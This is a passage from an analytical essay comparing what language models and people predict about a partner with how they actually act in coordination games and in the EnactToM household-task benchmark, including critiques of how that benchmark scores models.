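*DialToM* (2026) adopts the distinction to divide a benchmark about conversations into retrospective and prospective tasks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the same problem the "knowing-doing gap". In its example, GPT-4 could explain when asked that players of the battle of the sexes should take turns, but did not take turns when it played.

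### Telling the model what its partner will do

A model might also lose points because it is still exploring or because it plans badly, neither of which would be a specifically social failing. Riemer and colleagues' experiments with Llama 3 70B help to test these explanations, because some prompts included the move the partner was about to make. The table gives the points lost per round with fixed partners.

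| What the prompt contained | Rock-paper-scissors | Battle of the sexes | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs and earlier rounds | 0.444 | 1.391 | 0.996 |
| Also the model's own prediction | 0.256 | 1.613 | 0.550 |
| Instead, the partner's actual next move | 0.238 | 1.343 | 0.839 |
| Partner's move and a reminder to maximise points | 0.153 | 0.785 | 0.767 |
| The same, without the earlier rounds | 1.275 | 2.060 | 0.206 |
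| The same, without the payoffs | 0.103 | 0.883 | 0.241 |
| Counting program, for comparison | 0.083 | 0.211 | 0.086 |

Exploration cannot explain the losses of a model that already has the payoffs and its partner's next move, because exploring would give it no new information. Llama 3 had both and still did worse than the counting program, which started without either. In the battle of the sexes, Llama 3 only had to match its partner's choice, but it failed to do so in roughly one round in eleven, even with the reminder to maximise points.

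But poor inference about the partner cannot explain these losses either, because there was nothing to infer. Llama 3 only had to look up the best response in the payoff rules, and it seems to have been bad at this. Without the record of earlier rounds, it lost 1.275 points per round in rock-paper-scissors, more than a player choosing at random would lose. Without the payoffs, it did slightly better than with them. It apparently relied on the record, perhaps by repeating moves that had won, rather than working out which move would win.

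Riemer and colleagues conclude that the core problem is difficulty reasoning over long texts, which is not specific to reasoning about other minds. A useful control would replace the partner with a machine that always shows the same letter and keep everything else the same. If the model lost as many points, its failure would be a general weakness in decision-making. It would still be a bad partner, but its developers would need to improve how it uses payoffs and records, and better training in reading intentions might not help.

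### Good play with bad predictions

Training models to reason before answering largely removed the problem when partners were fixed. Riemer and colleagues tested one such model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, with the moves given their ordinary names instead of neutral letters. In rock-paper-scissors, it lost 0.074 points per round, slightly less than the counting program. But it correctly predicted 64 per cent of its partner's moves, and a player acting on those predictions would have lost 0.544 points per round, about seven times as much.

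The researchers call this result puzzling and ask whether training to reason might weaken a model's ability to predict. Another explanation is that the model did not need predictions to play well, because a player whose partner never changes can repeat whatever won last time.

The results with partners who change their moves fit this explanation. In one version of rock-paper-scissors, the partner always played the move that would have beaten the model's previous one. Repeating a winning move therefore loses, and the model lost 0.906 points per round, nearly as many as a random player. In the battle of the sexes, the partner copied the model's previous choice, so repeating a good choice works perfectly. The model lost only 0.045 points per round in that game, while the counting program lost 0.468.

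The paper also reports a loss of 4.789 points per round in the prisoner's dilemma with a partner who copied the model's last move. This figure must be a mistake or come from different payoffs. With the payoffs given, the best play averages about 8 points per round and the worst about 5, so the loss could not be much more than 3.

A player who simply repeats whichever choices scored well would do well with a partner who always hunts stag. So neither good play with a fixed partner nor a high rate of stag hunting in a single round shows that a model has inferred its partner's intentions.

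### Household tasks with private information

The partners in these games were deliberately simple. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the same gap in a more realistic setting, using 300 tasks in simulated 3D houses. Teams, nearly all of two or three agents, have to move objects and open or close furniture. Each agent can enter only some of the rooms, has information the others lack, and can send only a few messages. In half the tasks, agents also have private goals.

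A task counts as completed if the objects and furniture end up in the right state. At the end of each attempt, the agents also answer questions about what their teammates know, such as what another agent would report about whether a cabinet is open. Some questions have two or three layers, such as whether one agent knows that a second agent knows something. The researchers use task completion to measure functional theory of mind and the answers to measure literal theory of mind.

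An automated coding agent wrote the tasks. Software checked that each task was solvable, and two language models judged its quality. The researchers also ran each task with everyone's private information made public, and rejected it if the agents still failed, because the difficulty must have come from something other than missing information.

To make later tasks harder, the coding agent received examples of earlier ones. Leading models had failed 80 per cent of these examples for the standard split and 90 per cent for the hard split. The table shows how seven models did, averaged over three attempts at each task.

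| Model | Standard: tasks completed | Standard: belief questions | Hard: tasks completed | Hard: belief questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
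| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |
| Average | 18.7% | 19.1% | 5.2% | 45.0% |

Each split contains 150 tasks, but the percentages and standard errors match results from only 40 tasks per split. The last three models in the table also had some missing attempts, which the researchers counted as failures.

### Why the headline score is zero

Juneja and colleagues' main result is that all seven models scored 0 per cent on the hard split, while answering an average of 45 per cent of the belief questions correctly. The two scores are measured differently: the belief score is an average over single attempts, but a task counts as completed only if the model succeeds in all three attempts. The researchers prefer this stricter measure for task completion because they consider one success in three to be luck.

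Requiring three successes lowers any score that isn't close to perfect. If a model has a 5 per cent chance of completing a task and each attempt is independent, its chance of succeeding three times is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, so it would almost certainly score zero on 40 such tasks. A model with a 45 per cent chance would succeed all three times only 9 per cent of the time.

On single attempts, the models completed 5 per cent of the hard tasks and answered 45 per cent of the belief questions correctly. On the stricter measure, the averages were 0 and 16 per cent. There is a gap on both measures, but comparing 0 with 45 per cent exaggerates it because those figures come from different measures.

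The models showed no such gap on the standard split, where they averaged 19 per cent on both task completion and belief questions. Five of the seven models completed tasks at least as often as they answered belief questions correctly. On the hard split, task completion was about 14 percentage points lower and the score on belief questions was 26 points higher, so easier questions contributed more to the gap than harder tasks did.

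The way the researchers produced the tasks may explain part of this. They steered the coding agent towards tasks that models had failed to complete, but did not select for difficult belief questions. They also describe an acceptance test that kept only tasks a model failed with private information and passed with public information. Models will therefore perform poorly on these tasks almost by design. The tasks are useful for studying how models fail, but they cannot show how often models would fail in ordinary teamwork.

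### Whether the household tasks need more than social reasoning

Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures and attributed 37 of them to problems with tracking or sharing knowledge. In one task, an agent knew that a picture frame had to go on cabinet 43 but spent most of the attempt on its own jobs without telling anyone. A teammate guessed cabinet 40 and sent another agent there with the frame. The attempt was nearly over by the time the first agent mentioned cabinet 43.

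This looks like a failure to consider what teammates needed to know. It could also be poor planning, since an agent might understand that its teammates lack the information but put its own jobs first. In another case, an agent tried to message a teammate it could not reach, got an error naming the only teammate it could message, and later tried the first one again. That agent may have lost track of its instructions.

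Making all the information public removes the need to think about what others know, but it also removes the need to search, ration messages and plan around missing facts, so it does not isolate social reasoning either. *ToMAS* (2026), a benchmark built from failures in teams of language models, similarly treats some coordination failures as possible deficits in reasoning about partners and others as problems with protocols, tools or system design.

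Whether some of the failures were mistakes depends on what the agents wanted. In one mixed-motive task, the team needed a fridge to be open, but one agent had a private goal that required it to be closed. It told the others about the conflict in its first message. Juneja and colleagues count this as a mistake, because teammates could then block the private goal. It could equally be honesty, or a reasonable attempt to negotiate. An agent that closes the fridge may also understand its team well but prefer its private goal.

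The belief questions and the tasks also don't always depend on the same knowledge. The agents answer the questions at the end, so they may have learned an answer too late to use it. An agent told about cabinet 43 in the last turn could answer a question about it correctly but could no longer move the frame. Eight of the 40 failures involved agents who did a job without making sure that a teammate knew. But only the state of the house counts towards completing a task, so not mentioning an open fridge would cause a failure only if someone needed that information to do something else.

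Team success is also a different measure from regret. In the 4-3-2-0 game, a player who hunts hare with a committed hare hunter has no regret, even though the pair never catches a stag. In the household tasks, an agent that did everything it could would still fail if its teammate were hopeless. The low scores show that teams of these models coordinated badly, but not how well each agent responded to its teammates.

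The scores cover models available by May 2026. *ToMAS*, published that September, still cites the 0 per cent as evidence that leading models can report a partner's beliefs without acting on them. Juneja and colleagues give no human scores, so it isn't clear how hard people would find the tasks with the same rooms, messages and time limits.

Another test of how models act, which also included human participants, gave less discouraging results. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues set 600 tasks in which an agent has to make another character believe something by moving objects and directing people. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80 per cent of them and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, though changes in context affected it more than them. At least one model could therefore often choose actions for their effect on someone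 else's beliefs.

### What people do with beliefs about trust

Jansson and Eriksson (2015), in *Cooperation and Shared Beliefs about Trust in the Assurance Game*, changed what people believed about their partners in a stag hunt, also called an assurance game. Two players who cooperated got 150 Swedish kronor each, a player who cooperated alone got nothing, and a player who did not cooperate always got 100. The belief threshold is 100 / (50 + 100), or 2/3.

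In the first experiment, 234 students answered questions about how much they trusted people in general. The researchers labelled each student a "high truster" or a "low truster", and the students then played single rounds with different partners. When players knew their partner's label, they hunted stag 58 per cent of the time with high trusters and 31 per cent with low trusters. Their own level of trust made little difference. When the partner did not know the player's label, or the player could not tell whether the partner knew it, high trusters hunted stag 49 per cent of the time and low trusters 43 per cent.

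In the second experiment, the researchers gave 104 students arbitrary labels and told them the labels were arbitrary. The effect was even larger, with players hunting stag 67 per cent of the time with "high trusters" and 27 per cent with "low trusters". Players also hunted stag more often when their partner had seen them labelled as a high truster (59 per cent) than as a low truster (25 per cent).

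An arbitrary label can be useful if both players know about it, even though it reveals nothing about a person's character. If Ann expects Ben to hunt stag because of her label, she has a reason to hunt stag too, and Ben has a reason to expect her to. The label gives them a shared starting point for their beliefs about each other's beliefs.

In the second experiment, partners publicly labelled "high trusters" hunted stag 59 per cent of the time. This is below the threshold, so the best response was hare, which paid 100 kronor against an expected 88.5 for stag. Yet about two thirds of players chose stag. They may have overestimated how likely their partners were to hunt stag. They may also have predicted this correctly and chosen badly, or accepted a lower expected payoff because they liked the risk or cared about the partner. Jansson and Eriksson did not ask players what they expected, so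 the results do not show which explanation is right.

### People who contradict their own predictions

In Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* (2008), people played 14 two-player games with three options per player and stated how likely they thought their opponent was to choose each option. On average, they failed to choose the best response to their own stated beliefs in almost half of the games. Someone choosing at random would have failed in about two thirds.

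Random slips could explain some of this, especially near the threshold, where stag and hare have nearly the same expected payoff. The researchers therefore fitted a statistical model that allowed for noise in both choices and beliefs. Even with that allowance, they rejected the hypothesis that people's choices followed from their stated beliefs.

People's stated beliefs showed deeper strategic thinking than their choices did. They seemed to pay more attention to their opponent's incentives when predicting the opponent's move than when choosing their own. In a stag hunt, a player like this might recognise that the partner has good reason to hunt stag, but still choose hare after thinking mainly about the danger of getting nothing.

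These results weaken the second premise of Riemer and colleagues' argument, because people don't reliably act on their own predictions either. But they strengthen the case for testing actions, since a correct prediction doesn't reliably indicate how a person or a language model will act.

The models should not be scored against the human results, because the tasks differed. People in this experiment had to weigh uncertain beliefs in a series of unfamiliar games, while Llama 3 had 100 rounds with a partner who never changed and, in some conditions, had exact information about the partner's next move. A fair comparison would give people and models the same stag hunts, ask both for the probability that the partner will hunt stag, and count only the points they lose by not acting on that estimate.

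### Whether asking for a belief changes the choice

Asking players for a prediction may make them think about their partner when they otherwise would not have. To test this, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker had some people state their beliefs before choosing and others afterwards. An earlier version of their paper (2004) reports that asking had mostly insignificant effects on later choices in their games, but experiments with some other games have found that asking changes how people play.

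Showing a language model its own prediction of its partner's move can considerably change how well it plays. Adding Llama 3's prediction to its prompt cut its losses in rock-paper-scissors from 0.444 to 0.256 points per round, but raised them from 1.391 to 1.613 in the battle of the sexes. A model asked to predict and then choose in the same conversation may therefore choose differently than it would have without the prediction question.

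Asking players to predict a partner's move can change their own choice. Researchers can avoid this more easily with models than with people, because they can give the same history to separate copies. One copy only chooses, a second only predicts, and a third predicts and then chooses. Differences between the first and third copies' choices show the effect of asking for a prediction. The second copy provides the model's stated prediction without affecting the first copy's choice.

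This does not prove that the first copy made the same prediction before choosing. Mixtral's accuracy ranged from 34 to 97 per cent depending on the form of the question, so any single answer is uncertain evidence of the reason for a choice. Changing the evidence about the partner would be a further check. If the second copy's estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.8 after the partner has hunted stag several times, and the first copy switches from hare to stag in the 4-3-2-0 game, the first copy's choices at least respond to the same evidence. If it keeps hunting hare while the estimates rise, the problem is probably in its response.
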